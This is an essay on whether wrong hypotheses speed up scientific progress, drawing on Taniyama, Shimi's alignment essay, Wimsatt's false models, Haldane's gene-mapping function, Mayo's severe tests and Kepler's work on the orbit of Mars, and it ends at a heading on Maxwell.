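# Productive mistakes in science, and whether deliberately wrong early hypotheses speed up progress

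## What a productive mistake is, and what is claimed for it

A productive mistake is a wrong hypothesis, model or proposal that moves research forward through its failure or by-products. Scientists and philosophers have praised error in roughly these terms for four centuries. The current name goes back to recollections that the mathematician Goro Shimura published in 1989 of his friend Yutaka Taniyama, a Japanese number theorist who had died in 1958 at the age of 31. Shimura wrote that Taniyama was not a careless worker but had a gift for making many mistakes, "mostly in the right direction". Shimura envied the gift and tried to imitate it, but found that good mistakes are hard to make. He was blunter about Taniyama's carelessness in a later interview for the American television series *Nova*, which the Swiss university EPFL quotes on a page about Taniyama's best-known conjecture.

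In April 2022 Adam Shimi's *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* turned the remark into advice for AI alignment, a young field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. This is difficult partly because developers train these systems instead of writing their behaviour rule by rule, so a system can do well in training and still pursue something else. Shimi, who worked at the alignment start-up Conjecture, was writing about the field's conceptual side, where researchers use argument and mathematics to work out what the problem is and what could solve it.

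Taniyama's most famous mistake shows how broadly the word "mistake" can be used. According to MacTutor's *Yutaka Taniyama*, his reputation rests mainly on two problems he posed at a 1955 symposium in Tokyo and Nikko. They concern a link between elliptic curves and modular forms. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and a modular form is a function of complex numbers with unusually many symmetries. Mathematicians can attach an infinite series to either one, and Taniyama proposed that the series of an elliptic curve always comes from a function of the modular type.

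Harris (2023), in *Virtues of Priority*, breaks Taniyama's argument for this into two steps. First, if a conjecture by Helmut Hasse is true, the curve's series satisfies a certain equation. Second, by a theorem of Erich Hecke's, a series that satisfies such an equation comes from a modular form. The second step fails for two reasons. Hecke's theorem applies only to curves over the rational numbers, whereas Taniyama had also asked about larger number systems, and it applies only when the curve's conductor, a whole number attached to it, equals 1, which never happens. Yet the link between curves and modular forms was real. Shimura proposed a corrected version of the conjecture in the 1960s, André Weil brought in the conductor in 1967, which made the conjecture checkable by calculation, and Andrew Wiles later proved enough of it to settle Fermat's Last Theorem.

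Harris writes of Taniyama's errors that "The mistakes do not enhance the contribution". He says mathematicians prize the leap, together with reasoning good enough that any reader who knew Hasse's and Hecke's work could see the point of it. He adds that they would see no virtue in someone who published a new speculative intuition every week in the hope that one would come true. Anyone who credits the errors themselves has to argue that a more careful Taniyama would have achieved less, perhaps because he would have noticed the gap and left the problem off his list.

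### Three claims

People who praise error in science tend to run together three claims of very different strength.

1. Errors are unavoidable on the way to knowledge. A cook with a new oven will burn something before learning how hot it runs.
2. Some sincerely held wrong hypotheses bring more progress than they cost. A driver whose car will not start is sure the battery is flat, puts a meter on it, finds it full, and notices while bending over it that a cable has come loose.
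3. Choosing a hypothesis one already believes false can bring the answer sooner. A player of the word game Wordle knows that the answer ends in -IGHT and has half a dozen candidates left. She enters a word that cannot be the answer, because it tests several of the possible first letters at once.

The cook's burnt dinner does not justify burning another one deliberately. The driver's wrong guess helped partly because it could well have been right, which would have ended his search, and partly because it led him to the correct end of the car. The Wordle player enters a word she knows is wrong, so she cannot win on that turn. Her guess is worth making only because the game marks every letter correctly and immediately, and few research fields offer feedback like that.

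Much of the philosophical writing on error concerns the claim that it is unavoidable. Queiroz and Oliveira (2025), in *Error and the Progress of Science*, divide philosophers into traditionalists such as Francis Bacon and René Descartes, who thought the right method could keep error out of science, and progressivists such as Karl Popper and Paul Feyerabend, who thought nothing could. For Popper, scientists learn by testing theories and discarding those that fail. Feyerabend defined an error as a deviation from the accepted point of view, so a judgment of error is never final and a later generation may rehabilitate a discarded theory. That is a problem for any definition that relies on a hypothesis "turning out" wrong, though in most cases the judgment has stood. In *To Err is Science*, the historian and philosopher of science Douglas Allchin examines four important research programmes in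 twentieth-century biology and finds substantial error in every one. This is decent evidence that scientists cannot avoid mistakes, but it doesn't show that they should want more of them. Anyone who calls for more mistakes, faster, also needs at least the claim that some sincere errors do more good than harm.

Shimi wrote that he would not have bet on any alignment proposal then current, yet he wanted more work on all of them. He went through seven lines of research and gave a doubt and a benefit for each. For instance, John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds, roughly, that very different minds will settle on the same high-level concepts. Shimi was unsure whether it is correct, but he thought it had improved how people reason about the fragility of human values. He argued that any one angle on a problem yields diminishing returns in evidence, so a field learns more from researchers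 who look from many angles than from ten copies of its best researcher. He expected most of the results to be "garbage". He also thought the field had 5 to 15 years, a range whose lower end falls in April 2027, so he wanted it to make as many productive mistakes as it could and learn from them quickly.

The seven lines of work were all sincere attempts on the problem by people who, Shimi stressed, understood its basic difficulties. He valued the parts of that work that might survive, and was not recommending any of it for being false or calling for deliberate error. One reader, commenting on *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, granted that Shimi was not telling anyone to aim for wacky long shots, but worried that a deliberate push for variety could still produce many approaches that had abandoned principled thinking too early. Shimi was about to make such a push himself, with an incubator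 called Refine.

The comments raise two further objections, the first of which is survivorship bias. People remember the great ideas that first looked like garbage and forget the many bad ideas that looked the same. The second objection is less familiar and probably more serious for alignment. In the usual stories, an unpromising idea eventually leads to the solution of *some* important problem, whereas alignment researchers need their failed ideas to help with one particular problem. Not all of Shimi's own examples meet that standard. He cites computer science as a product of the debate over the foundations of mathematics, but the people in that debate were looking for secure foundations.

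### Which errors count

Allchin's best example of a wrong hypothesis, as opposed to other kinds of research error, is Christiaan Eijkman's work on beriberi, a disease now traced to a lack of vitamin B1. Eijkman began looking for a microbe in 1886, guided by the new germ theory of disease. He found a similar illness in chickens, traced it to a diet of polished white rice, and showed that the discarded rice coating cured it. He and the head of Java's public health service then compared diets and illness among 280,000 prisoners in 100 prisons and found the same pattern. He concluded that the white rice carried a bacterium and the coating an antitoxin. Although this explanation was wrong, prisons that changed their rice saw less beriberi. His successor, Gerrit Grijns, looked at the same facts and supposed that white rice lacked a nutrient. He then showed that other diets short of the nutrient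 also caused the disease and that foods such as a local bean prevented it. Eijkman reportedly rejected the idea of vitamins even after others had introduced it, though he later shared a Nobel Prize for their discovery.

A botched measurement is different from a productive mistake. For nearly twenty years, biochemists searched for high-energy molecules that they thought must carry energy between two stages of a cell's metabolism. Researchers reported finding such molecules sixteen times, but they do not exist. In one case, a laboratory had not properly rinsed away its radioactive iodine, and the signal came from the iodine itself. Another laboratory found the fault by repeating the procedure, and the lesson was mostly about how to rinse samples. The distinction is sometimes less clear. Paul Boyer's reported finding, published in *Science* in 1963, rested on a sound measurement of a real compound,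 but the compound belonged to a different reaction.

Fraud involves no observation at all, and colleagues who trust invented data can reason correctly and still reach false conclusions. A project can also fail for reasons unrelated to whether its hypothesis is true. If the money runs out or too few patients enrol, the hypothesis remains as open as before. A project that clearly refutes its starting hypothesis, however, has succeeded. The number of failed projects is therefore a poor measure of the number of wrong ideas.

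### Working on an idea without believing it

Shimi's essay opens by asking whether someone can consistently bet on no proposal and still want more work on every one. They can, for a reason the philosopher Larry Laudan gave in the 1970s. Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as true or relying on it, from pursuing it, which means working on it. A young theory that is solving problems at a good rate can be worth pursuing while an older rival with a longer record is still the one to accept. For instance, Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy, another of Shimi's examples, did not at first predict observations as well as Ptolemy's. An astronomer could sensibly have worked on Copernicus's system while still using Ptolemy's for calculations.

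A researcher can pursue a hypothesis she does not accept without deliberately choosing a wrong one. Suppose that five explanations of a result are equally likely and exactly one is true. Whichever she picks, she thinks it 80% likely to be false, but it is reasonable to pursue because it may be right. Someone who chooses a hypothesis she already believes is false must have a different motive, which is to learn from its failure. Shimi comes fairly close to this, since he would have bet against every proposal he listed, but he was still pursuing them in the ordinary way because he hoped to find some truth in each.

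The distinction also affects how much harm a false hypothesis does. The person pursuing it may lose some months, but people who have accepted it and built on it can lose far more.

### What "speeds up" means

An error sped up a discovery if the same people would have made the discovery later without it. Historians can't observe when that would have been, because events happened only once, but they can argue that one answer is more plausible than another. Eijkman might have found the missing nutrient earlier if he had never heard of germs, since Grijns found it by dropping the assumption that a germ was to blame. But Eijkman was hunting for a microbe when he came upon the rice, so he might not have been any faster without that idea. Researchers can compare runs with and without the error in simulations and in experiments with many groups.

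Whether a wrong hypothesis helped also depends on what it is compared with. The relevant alternative is what the scientists would otherwise have tried, which would often have been another wrong idea. Almost any hypothesis looks good if the alternative is having none, but no wrong hypothesis does if the alternative is having the right one from the start. People still quote older sayings in praise of error, but these rely on easier comparisons.

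The best-known claim for productive mistakes is Bacon's. In the *Novum Organum* (1620), he held that truth emerges sooner from error than from confusion, so he allowed investigators to attempt a first interpretation once they had completed the initial tables of instances. According to Queiroz and Oliveira, he did not think error was inevitable and expected a sound inductive method to eliminate it.

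Augustus De Morgan, a Victorian mathematician, had little patience with that method. "Wrong hypotheses, rightly worked from, have produced more useful results than unguided observation", he wrote in *A Budget of Paradoxes* (1872). By working rightly he meant drawing out the necessary consequences of a supposition and only then looking for them in nature. Johannes Kepler was his example. Kepler tried one hypothesis after another until he had the approximate orbits of the planets, and then imagined a force in the sun that weakens in proportion to distance. Ismaël Bouillaud denied that there was any such force but said that, if there were, it would weaken with the square of the distance. Isaac Newton tested the square law on the moon and it held. Kepler had the wrong law and Bouillaud wrongly rejected the force, and Newton could use something from both. Still, De Morgan's comparison is with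 observation that has no hypothesis behind it, such as the meteorological stations of his day, from which he expected nothing. (Weather forecasting did later come to depend on networks of that kind, along with physical theory to make sense of the readings.)

In *General Summary and Conclusion*, the last chapter of *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin called false facts highly injurious to science because they often endure for a long time. These are the botched measurements and the frauds. He thought false views "do little harm" if they are "supported by some evidence", since everyone enjoys proving them false, and the refutation closes one path to error and often opens the road to truth. He expected some of his own views to prove erroneous. But a hypothesis chosen for its falsity would usually fail his condition about evidence. He also assumed that many people would be quick to refute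 false views. The biochemists who searched for high-energy molecules had plenty of critics of each reported discovery, yet they took nearly two decades to give up the underlying idea.

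## How a false model can lead to a truer one

In Karl Popper's account, scientists learn from a wrong hypothesis by making a conjecture that rules out some results and then trying to refute it. As the philosopher Deborah Mayo (1996) explains in *Learning from Error*, if a hypothesis implies one experimental outcome and a different one occurs, the hypothesis is false. In Popper's view, surviving a test doesn't make a hypothesis probable or even reliable, but scientists should prefer it to the rivals that failed because it may still be true.

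On this account, every refutation is a gain because it leaves one fewer hypothesis to consider, though the gain may be very small. Popper conceded that infinitely many other hypotheses would pass the same tests, so ruling one out still leaves infinitely many.

It can also be hard to tell what a failed test refutes. Suppose someone thinks a lamp's bulb is good, but gets no light when they press the switch. The bulb may be dead, or the lamp may be unplugged. Scientific predictions depend on many more side assumptions, about instruments, samples and anything else that might affect the result. The French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. Quine argued that a failed prediction counts against the whole set of assumptions, and that nobody can tell by logic alone which one to drop.

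Popper accepted the point and said that scientists have to decide which side assumptions to trust. Imre Lakatos, who tried to improve on Popper's account, thought such decisions reckless. He allowed scientists to protect a "hard core" of central ideas and blame the assumptions around it, as long as their changes to those assumptions led to new predictions. As Mayo points out, Lakatos admitted that sufficiently brilliant scientists could keep a false programme going this way. The biochemists who spent nearly twenty years looking for high-energy molecules did something similar, with less success, by blaming each failure on the candidate molecule rather than their central idea.

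If nobody can tell which assumption failed, the researchers have spent time and effort on a wrong hypothesis and learned only that at least one of their assumptions is wrong. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants scientists to make more mistakes.

### Wimsatt on localising the error

In *False Models as Means to Truer Theories*, a chapter first published in 1987, the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt calls the Duhem-Quine thesis a piece of philosophers' mythology. The thesis holds that a failed prediction can't by itself show which of the assumptions behind it is wrong. But car mechanics and pathologists work out every day which part of a system caused a failure, and scientists do the same with their models and then repair the faulty part.

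This doesn't refute Duhem and Quine if they were making a point about logic. The owner of the dark lamp still can't deduce that the bulb is dead, but she can try it in another lamp. Similarly, Wimsatt's condition for learning from a false model is that the model and the tools for studying it allow researchers to trace its failure to a particular part or assumption.

By a model, Wimsatt means either a set of equations with an interpretation or a proposed mechanism. He lists seven ways in which one can be false:

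1. It holds only locally, and someone applies it more widely.
2. It is an idealisation, such as a planet treated as a point that has mass but no size. Nothing in nature meets its conditions exactly, though some things come close.
3. It is incomplete. It leaves out one or more real causes but describes the others roughly correctly.
4. Its gaps also distort the causes it does include, for instance by making two unconnected things look connected.
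5. It is wrong-headed. The interactions are wrong, and many of the things it mentions do not exist.
6. It only describes the data, as a trend line does, and makes no claim about what produces them.
7. It does not fit the data, which may be all that anyone knows about it.

Wimsatt expects the most from idealised and incomplete models, and little from wrong-headed ones or from a mere failure to fit the data. He also thinks some false models are so far off, or so hard to diagnose, that researchers do better to start from something else.

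That limit excludes some of the mistakes people praise. Eijkman's bacterium and antitoxin did not exist, so his explanation of beriberi looks wrong-headed in Wimsatt's sense. It helped anyway because the link between white rice and the disease was real. Wimsatt allows that a wrong-headed model may be useful when people can treat it as a mere description of the data. James Clerk Maxwell's imaginary vortices in the ether, which he used to develop his equations for electromagnetism, are a harder case for Wimsatt.

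Wimsatt lists twelve uses for false models. A crude model can be the first in a series of better ones, or it can be a simple place to work out an answer that carries over to a complicated model. Two false models can mark the extremes, with the real case presumably between them. Several models with different false assumptions may also all give the same result, an idea the ecologist Richard Levins expressed as "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies." The shared result then probably doesn't depend on any of those assumptions.

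A model can even describe something that everyone knows does not exist. Wimsatt asks why no species has three sexes that must all meet to reproduce. Suppose that an animal has a 50% chance of meeting another fertile animal in time. With two equally common sexes, its chance of meeting a suitable mate is 1 in 4. With three, it has to meet one of each of the other two, and the chance falls to 1 in 36. With four, it is 1 in 512. The model leaves out almost everything about real animals but still gives a fair reason why such a species would do badly.

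The most important use of a false model in discovery is as a template. Researchers take a model that captures the largest effect, compare its predictions with the data, and study the differences. If the differences have a pattern, the model probably omits a cause. Wimsatt's main example comes from the early years of genetics.

### Mapping genes with two false models

Genes lie along chromosomes, which come in pairs. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, the two members of a pair can exchange matching segments, which is called crossing over. Two genes on the same chromosome tend to be inherited together, but a crossover between them separates them. The recombination frequency, R, is the percentage of eggs or sperm in which the two genes have been separated.

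In 1911 the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan suggested that genes further apart on a chromosome would separate more often. Two years later Alfred Sturtevant, a member of Morgan's group, used this idea to map six mutations on one fruit-fly chromosome. The simplest model is R = D, where R is the recombination frequency (how often two genes separate) and D is the map distance (the average number of crossovers between them). Distances along a line add up, so recombination frequencies should too. If gene B lies between genes A and C, and A and B recombine 10% of the time and B and C 15%, then A and C should recombine 25% of the time.

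For genes that were close together, the real frequencies did add up. Over longer distances, the frequency measured between A and C was lower than the sum of the frequencies for A–B and B–C, and the shortfall grew with distance. Morgan's group faced the Duhem-Quine difficulty, because the prediction assumes both that the genes lie in a line and that breeders can detect every crossover. They kept the assumption of a line and attributed the shortfall to double crossovers. If two crossovers occur between A and C, the second undoes the effect of the first, so a breeder who tracks only A and C counts none. A breeder can check this by also tracking B, because a double crossover moves the middle gene and leaves the outer two together.

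In 1919 the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane calculated how large the shortfall should be if crossovers happen at random, so that one has no effect on where the next occurs. Two genes end up apart only if the number of crossovers between them is odd. With an average of D random crossovers, the chance of exactly k is e^(−D) × D^k / k!, and adding up the terms for odd k gives

R = 0.5(1 − e^(−2D))

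At D = 0.5, for instance, about 61% of eggs or sperm have no crossover between the two genes, 30% have one, 8% have two and 1% have three. Those with one or three crossovers add up to 31.6%, while the simple model gives 50%.

| Map distance, D | Simple model | Haldane's function |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 4.8% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 9.1% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 19.7% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 31.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 43.2% |

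Haldane's function is false too. He described it as the case of an "infinitely flexible chromosome", and real chromosomes are stiffer. In data that Hermann Muller collected in Morgan's group, recombination matched distance up to about D = 0.23, where Haldane's function gives only 18%. Muller's flies had fewer double crossovers than chance would produce because one crossover makes another nearby unlikely, an effect geneticists call interference. Wimsatt estimates that interference extends over a distance of about 0.18 or 0.19, based on the points at which Haldane's curve and Muller's data visibly leave the straight line.

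If crossovers between A and B (10%) and between B and C (15%) were independent, 10% × 15% = 1.5% of eggs or sperm would have one in each interval. Each of these double crossovers adds one to the A–B count and one to the B–C count but nothing to the A–C count, so A and C would recombine 10 + 15 − (2 × 1.5) = 22% of the time. If a breeder finds 24%, only 0.5% of eggs or sperm had double crossovers, a third of what chance predicts. The breeder can infer that double crossovers happen because 24% is below the 25% expected without them, and that something is suppressing them because it is above 22%.

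Wimsatt's condition helps explain why geneticists could learn so much from these two models. Haldane derived his function from a physical picture, so each false assumption corresponded to a definite property of a chromosome, such as its stiffness. The curve also had roughly the right shape, straight at short distances and levelling off at 50%. If the shape had been wrong, geneticists would have had less reason to think the model was only missing a cause, and they could not have trusted the remainder.

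Sturtevant had already inferred interference in 1913, six years before Haldane published, by tracking a middle gene and finding no double crossovers over short distances. Morgan's group doesn't seem to have used Haldane's function in the debates that followed, and Wimsatt was the one who later plotted Muller's data against Haldane's curve. But the group did reason the same way without the formula, comparing their flies with what random crossing over would produce. The example is therefore good evidence that people can learn from a model they know to be false, but weaker evidence that Haldane's model sped up anyone's work.

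Haldane's example also supports only a narrow version of the claim that choosing a false hypothesis can lead to the answer sooner. His assumption was false in a known respect but close to the truth in most others. He used the random case as a baseline rather than proposing an answer he thought was wrong, much as a doctor compares a patient's temperature with the normal one without believing that the patient is well.

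The sincere mistakes of Morgan's opponents are some evidence that such mistakes can do more good than harm. William Castle, also looking at the shortfalls in 1919, attributed them to the assumption that genes lie in a line. He doubted that a complicated organic molecule would be shaped like a string. He cut wires to lengths proportional to the raw recombination frequencies, joined them up, and got a three-dimensional figure. Logic alone could not settle the question, but Muller settled it in 1920 with further data. He followed Castle's own rules with six genes and got a figure that put the recombination frequency of the outermost pair at 49.3%, but he had measured 41.6%. Bending the figure to correct this made the shorter distances too short, so no geometrical figure fit the data.

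Richard Goldschmidt had proposed a different alternative in 1917. He supposed that each gene leaves the chromosome to do its work in the cell and returns to its place by a chemical attraction. Different versions of the same gene have similar attractions, so they occasionally take each other's places. Sturtevant saw that genes would then swap places independently, whereas on Morgan's account a gene that crosses over should take its neighbours with it. In flies, neighbouring genes did cross over together. Calvin Bridges added that if a gene switches places 1% of the time on Goldschmidt's account, it should switch back 99% of the time in the next generation, and that did not happen either. As far as Wimsatt can tell, nobody had stated the test about neighbours before Goldschmidt proposed his idea, so the idea was useful. It also took little work to refute, since Morgan's group already had the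 data and did so the same year.

### Finding out which assumption failed

Morgan's group had independent ways to check its assumptions, and Mayo explains where such checks come from. She complains that Popper's tests are "white-glove affairs of logical analysis", which detect only that there is an error somewhere. Working scientists know much about particular errors because they have made them before. They keep a mental list of the usual ones, such as mistaking a coincidence for a cause, and design the next experiment to avoid them. They also learn what effect each error has. When a critic said that temperature differences might explain Jean Perrin's results on Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid, Perrin showed that such differences produce a current easily distinguished from the jitter.

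Some of this learning involves producing an error on purpose. After an antibiotic capsule stuck in Mayo's throat and apparently caused an ulcer, she left another in a glass of water for several days and watched what happened to the coating. This was a deliberate mistake of a sort, but she already knew roughly what had gone wrong and wanted to see how it happened.

The most important idea in Mayo's account is the severe test. A test is severe if it has an overwhelmingly good chance of revealing a particular error when the error is present, but not otherwise. A patient who tests negative for an infection on several very reliable blood tests has good reason to think she doesn't have it. Scientists can check their side assumptions in the same way until the main hypothesis is the only plausible source of a failed prediction. They don't need to know every possible cause of a result, because if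 they assign patients to two groups at random, unknown causes will tend to affect both groups equally.

Mayo thus answers Duhem and Quine better than Wimsatt's mechanics do, since she explains how an investigator can justify blaming one part. Her account also complicates the advice to make more mistakes, faster. A wrong hypothesis is only as instructive as the tests available for it and its side assumptions, so researchers in a field with few severe tests can make many mistakes and learn very little from them.

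Severe tests deal with errors that someone has thought of. Douglas Allchin (2012), in *Teaching the Nature of Science through Scientific Errors*, provides a wider list of places to look, arranged by where an error arises between the laboratory bench and the newspaper:

- Material errors involve the samples or the procedure. One team linked a virus to chronic fatigue syndrome, apparently because its samples and reagents were contaminated.
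- Observational errors include samples that are too small. American regulators approved the drug Avastin for breast cancer in 2008 on the strength of early studies, but the benefit disappeared when researchers studied more patients.
- Conceptual errors are faults of reasoning. The biologist E. O. Wilson explained the social life of ants by their genetics and later came to think that the cause ran largely the other way.
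- Discursive errors arise in communication. In 2010 NASA promoted a paper about bacteria that supposedly built arsenic into their DNA before other scientists had had a chance to criticise it.

Wimsatt is mainly interested in faults inside a model, but the fault can be far outside it. Allchin repeats a story from the chemistry teacher Herb Bassow about E. Bächlin, a graduate student in the 1920s who had trouble measuring the wavelength of X-rays. The trouble went back to a wrong figure for the viscosity of air, which Robert Millikan had used to calculate the charge of the electron. Other scientists used Millikan's charge to calculate Avogadro's number, which converts between the scale of atoms and the scale of the laboratory. They then used that number to calculate the spacing of atoms in a salt crystal, and the spacing to calculate the wavelength. By Bassow's count, the chain included errors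 by five Nobel Prize winners.

Allchin adds that scientists developed many standard methods in response to past errors. For example, they introduced blind trials because of the placebo effect, and they calibrate instruments because instruments malfunction. This is a lasting benefit of error, but it comes mostly from faulty observations, so it gives no reason to propose more wrong hypotheses.

A list of error types may be of limited help to someone who is still working on the problem. *Identifying Error Types on Behalf of Better Science*, a reply to a 1982 paper by the philosopher William Bechtel, finds little in his error types beyond what is in the first chapter of a freshman textbook and what a scientist could know only by foreseeing the future. Augustus De Morgan doubted in 1847 that anyone could classify the ways in which people go wrong. Hon quotes him at the head of *Towards a Typology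 of Experimental Errors* and then suggests a classification for experiments alone. The sceptics have a point about cases like Bächlin's, because "check your constants" would have been sound advice, but he had many constants to check. A list is more useful for common errors, which is probably why Allchin wants to teach it to schoolchildren.

### Falsehoods that scientists keep

Better models mostly replace the false ones Wimsatt describes, but the philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that other false models are worth keeping. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022), she gives the example of the speed of sound in air. To calculate it, scientists treat the relevant quantities as uniform throughout a sample of air, although they fluctuate from place to place. Elgin thinks the scientists are right to do this, because such models let people understand reality in ways they could not if they kept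 strictly to the truth.

One might reply that people still understand a truth, which is that the fluctuations make little difference to the answer, and that the false model is just a convenient way to express it. On either view nobody has made a mistake, because the physicist who assumes uniform air has no false beliefs about air. Allchin, by contrast, counts every idealisation as an error, though a potentially fruitful one, and gives Galileo's law of the pendulum as an example because it holds only approximately and for small swings. That usage makes error look far more common and more useful than it is. Elgin's felicitous falsehoods are a good reason to tolerate inaccurate models, but not to want more scientists to be wrong.

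Scientists can also keep a false model but give up on learning from it. Interference varies so much from case to case that geneticists have struggled to derive a general equation for it from a mechanism, and many have simply fitted curves. Joseph Felsenstein proposed one such curve in 1979. It fits the data fairly well and includes Haldane's function as a special case. Felsenstein observed that its lack of precision made it "practically invulnerable to disproof", which Wimsatt considers a doubtful advantage. The infinitely flexible chromosome model was useful because it failed in a way that geneticists could interpret.

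### Arguing for a claim one does not believe

Haldane stated his unrealistic assumption and set out alternatives for stiffer chromosomes beside it. Other scientists publish a doubtful hypothesis as their conclusion. The philosophers Dang and Bright (2021) defend this practice in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*. They imagine a scientist who follows the best methods of her field for months and arrives at a new hypothesis. She knows the existing literature is against it on balance, and she doesn't fully believe it herself. She argues for it in a leading journal anyway, and later work proves it false. Dang and Bright think she behaved as a scientist should.

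One historical example is William Henry Bragg. From 1907 to 1912 he argued that X-rays and gamma rays consist of particles, each a positive and a negative charge bound together. The leading theory was that they were pulses in the ether, and Bragg knew that Charles Barkla's scattering experiments favoured it. In 1908 he wrote in *Nature* that the experimental proof for gamma rays was "almost surely" a proof for X-rays too. He was more cautious in a 1910 letter to the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld, calling his neutral pair the best model available and saying he had no right to claim more. In 1912 other physicists diffracted X-rays through crystals, a result that neutral pairs could not explain. Bragg won a Nobel Prize in 1915 for work that grew out of this discovery.

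Dang and Bright generalize from such cases. They argue that a field makes progress when its members divide up the possible approaches, and that people who follow different approaches will publish conflicting conclusions. Bragg used high-energy X-rays, which behave more like particles, and Barkla used low-energy ones, which behave more like waves. Physicists learned from the conflict that the way X-rays are produced affects their energy. A rule against publishing false conclusions would stop this process. A rule that scientists must believe their conclusions would be no better. Anyone who knows how often new findings fail has reason to doubt her own, so the rule would reward ignorance or arrogance. Dang and Bright propose the weaker standard that an author's conclusion should be one she would be justified in believing if her only evidence were her own properly conducted study and the literature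 her field expects her to consult.

The argument about dividing up approaches is convincing, and it supports the claim that some sincere errors are worth making. The Bragg case is less convincing as an example of a scientist disbelieving his own conclusion. His letter to Sommerfeld suggests he thought he had part of the truth, and he was right, since physicists now think that X-rays have properties of both particles and waves. Dang and Bright also don't show that physicists would have taken longer to understand X-rays if Bragg had published the same experiments with a more modest conclusion.

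Dang and Bright apply their standard only to what scientists tell one another, and hold advice to governments and the public to a higher one. But journalists, patients and officials also read journals. When they explained their view in Nautilus, Dang and Bright used the example of research on face masks, noting that scientists debating policy would draw on hundreds of conflicting studies. Scientists write such studies for one another, but the studies also reach the public.

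In *Rational Endorsement*, Will Fleisher describes a state of mind that a scientist like Zahra might have. His example is Ellie, an entomologist who studies the Madagascan sunset moth. Most of her colleagues think the moth's bright colours warn predators that it is toxic. Ellie also thinks this is more likely, but she decides to work on the neglected idea that the moths use the colours to signal to each other. Fleisher says she endorses the signalling theory. She is ready to assert it, feels obliged to defend it, reasons from it, plans her research around it, and sticks with it when contrary evidence appears. She also regards it as a live possibility and aims to promote healthy inquiry. Endorsing a theory therefore involves more than pursuing it, since a scientist can work on an idea without asserting or defending it.

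Ellie's reasons need not be evidence for the theory. In a later paper, *A Defense of Endorsement*, Fleisher mentions that a theory may be easy to test, or that nobody else may be working on it. He admits that a lack of other supporters is, if anything, a reason to doubt a theory. But it can still be a good reason for one more person to take it up.

Ellie may endorse a theory that she thinks is unlikely, but not one that she knows is false, because she has to be able to hope that it will turn out true. Fleisher's account therefore covers researchers who support unlikely theories, but it doesn't justify arguing for a hypothesis already known to be wrong. Someone can still use such a hypothesis without claiming that it is true, just as a Wordle player can test several letters by entering a word they know isn't the answer.

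Elizabeth Jackson objects to Fleisher's view that endorsement is spineless, since a philosopher could assert a theory in a conference talk and then say over drinks that he is only about 40% confident in it. Fleisher replies that it takes courage to keep defending a view against strong evidence, and humility to admit that the evidence is strong. He now also accepts that a person can both believe and endorse the same claim.

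The other objection is that such assertions are insincere. Fleisher replies that a scientist who reports an experimental result expects colleagues to take her word for it, so she needs strong grounds. But when she advocates a controversial theory, she expects them to argue with her rather than rely on her word, so she isn't deceiving them.

This is a good answer if readers can tell which kind of statement they are reading. Bragg's readers in 1908 could not easily tell, because he described his favoured theory as something close to an experimental result. Dang and Bright acknowledge, without pursuing the idea, that scientists could avoid the problem by hedging and presenting a doubtful conclusion as a candidate for further work. Hedging would have little downside. Bragg could have told *Nature* what he later told Sommerfeld, that the neutral pair was the best model anyone had devised so far,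 and Barkla would still have had every reason to reply.

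## What the history of science shows about wrong hypotheses

Johannes Kepler was more open than Bragg about the weakness of his theory. He admitted that one of his models of the orbit of Mars was false, but kept using it because he knew which of its results he could trust.

### Kepler's stand-in for the orbit of Mars

When Kepler began working on Mars in about 1601, he had the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations, which were accurate to about 2 arcminutes, or a thirtieth of a degree. No existing model of planetary motion was nearly that accurate. According to *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* (2014), a set of lecture notes from Tufts University, errors in the predicted position of Mars could exceed 4 degrees.

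Kepler started with a fairly traditional model in which Mars travelled round a circle, with the Sun a little to one side of the centre. On the other side was the equant, a point from which Mars would appear to move at a constant rate. Ptolemy had put the centre of such circles halfway between the equant and the Earth. Kepler put the Sun in the Earth's place and worked out the position of the centre from observations. He used oppositions, the moments when the Earth passes between the Sun and Mars, because an observer on Earth then sees Mars in the same direction as an observer on the Sun would. He calculated twelve oppositions from Brahe's records and fitted the model to four of them by trial and error, which took 70 attempts. The model matched the other eight to within 2 arcminutes and 12 arcseconds, with an average error of about 50 arcseconds.

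The model fit the data as well as the data allowed, but it was wrong. It put the centre of the circle a little more than 0.6 of the way from the Sun to the equant. When Kepler used other observations to calculate how far Mars was from the Sun, he found that the centre should be near the halfway point. Moving it there made the predicted directions wrong by up to 8 arcminutes. No position of the centre gave both the right directions and the right distances, so he had to give up the circle, the equant or both.

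Modern algebra explains why the directions had been so good. Let E be the distance from the Sun to the equant, as a fraction of the circle's radius, and let c be how far along that line the centre lies. Suppose Mars has turned through an angle M since its furthest point from the Sun, as seen from the equant. Seen from the Sun, it has turned through an angle that is smaller by approximately

E sin M − ½cE² sin 2M

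The position of the centre affects only the second term, which is much smaller than the first because E is about 0.19. The real orbit is an ellipse, and to this level of accuracy it gives the same formula with c = 0.625. A circle with its centre at about 0.6 therefore gives almost the right directions, while one with its centre at 0.5 is wrong by up to 7.4 arcminutes. Kepler did not have this formula, but he worked out that the directions depend much more on the equant than on the centre.

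Kepler called the model his "vicarious hypothesis", or stand-in. It gave him the direction of Mars from the Sun on any date, including the many dates when Mars was far from opposition. Mars returns to the same place in its orbit every 687 days, when the Earth is at a different place in its own. Kepler took sets of observations 687 days apart, used the stand-in for the direction of Mars, and triangulated the Earth's orbit. He found that astronomers had misplaced the centre of that orbit too. With the Earth's orbit corrected, he could measure the distances of Mars and show that its path was not a circle. He made further mistakes on the way. *Tres intentos fallidos para determinar la órbita de Marte* describes how he arrived at one later shape by combining the vicarious hypothesis with an oval orbit, both of which were false. By 1605 he had found that the orbit was an ellipse.

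This is probably the best historical example of someone making progress with a hypothesis he already knew to be false. But Kepler had built it as a serious attempt and didn't choose it for being false. He found out which of its results were reliable and used only those. He also depended on the accuracy of Brahe's observations. Earlier astronomers had worked to about 10 arcminutes, and the model with its centre at the halfway point would have met that standard.

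### Maxwell's vortices and idle wheels

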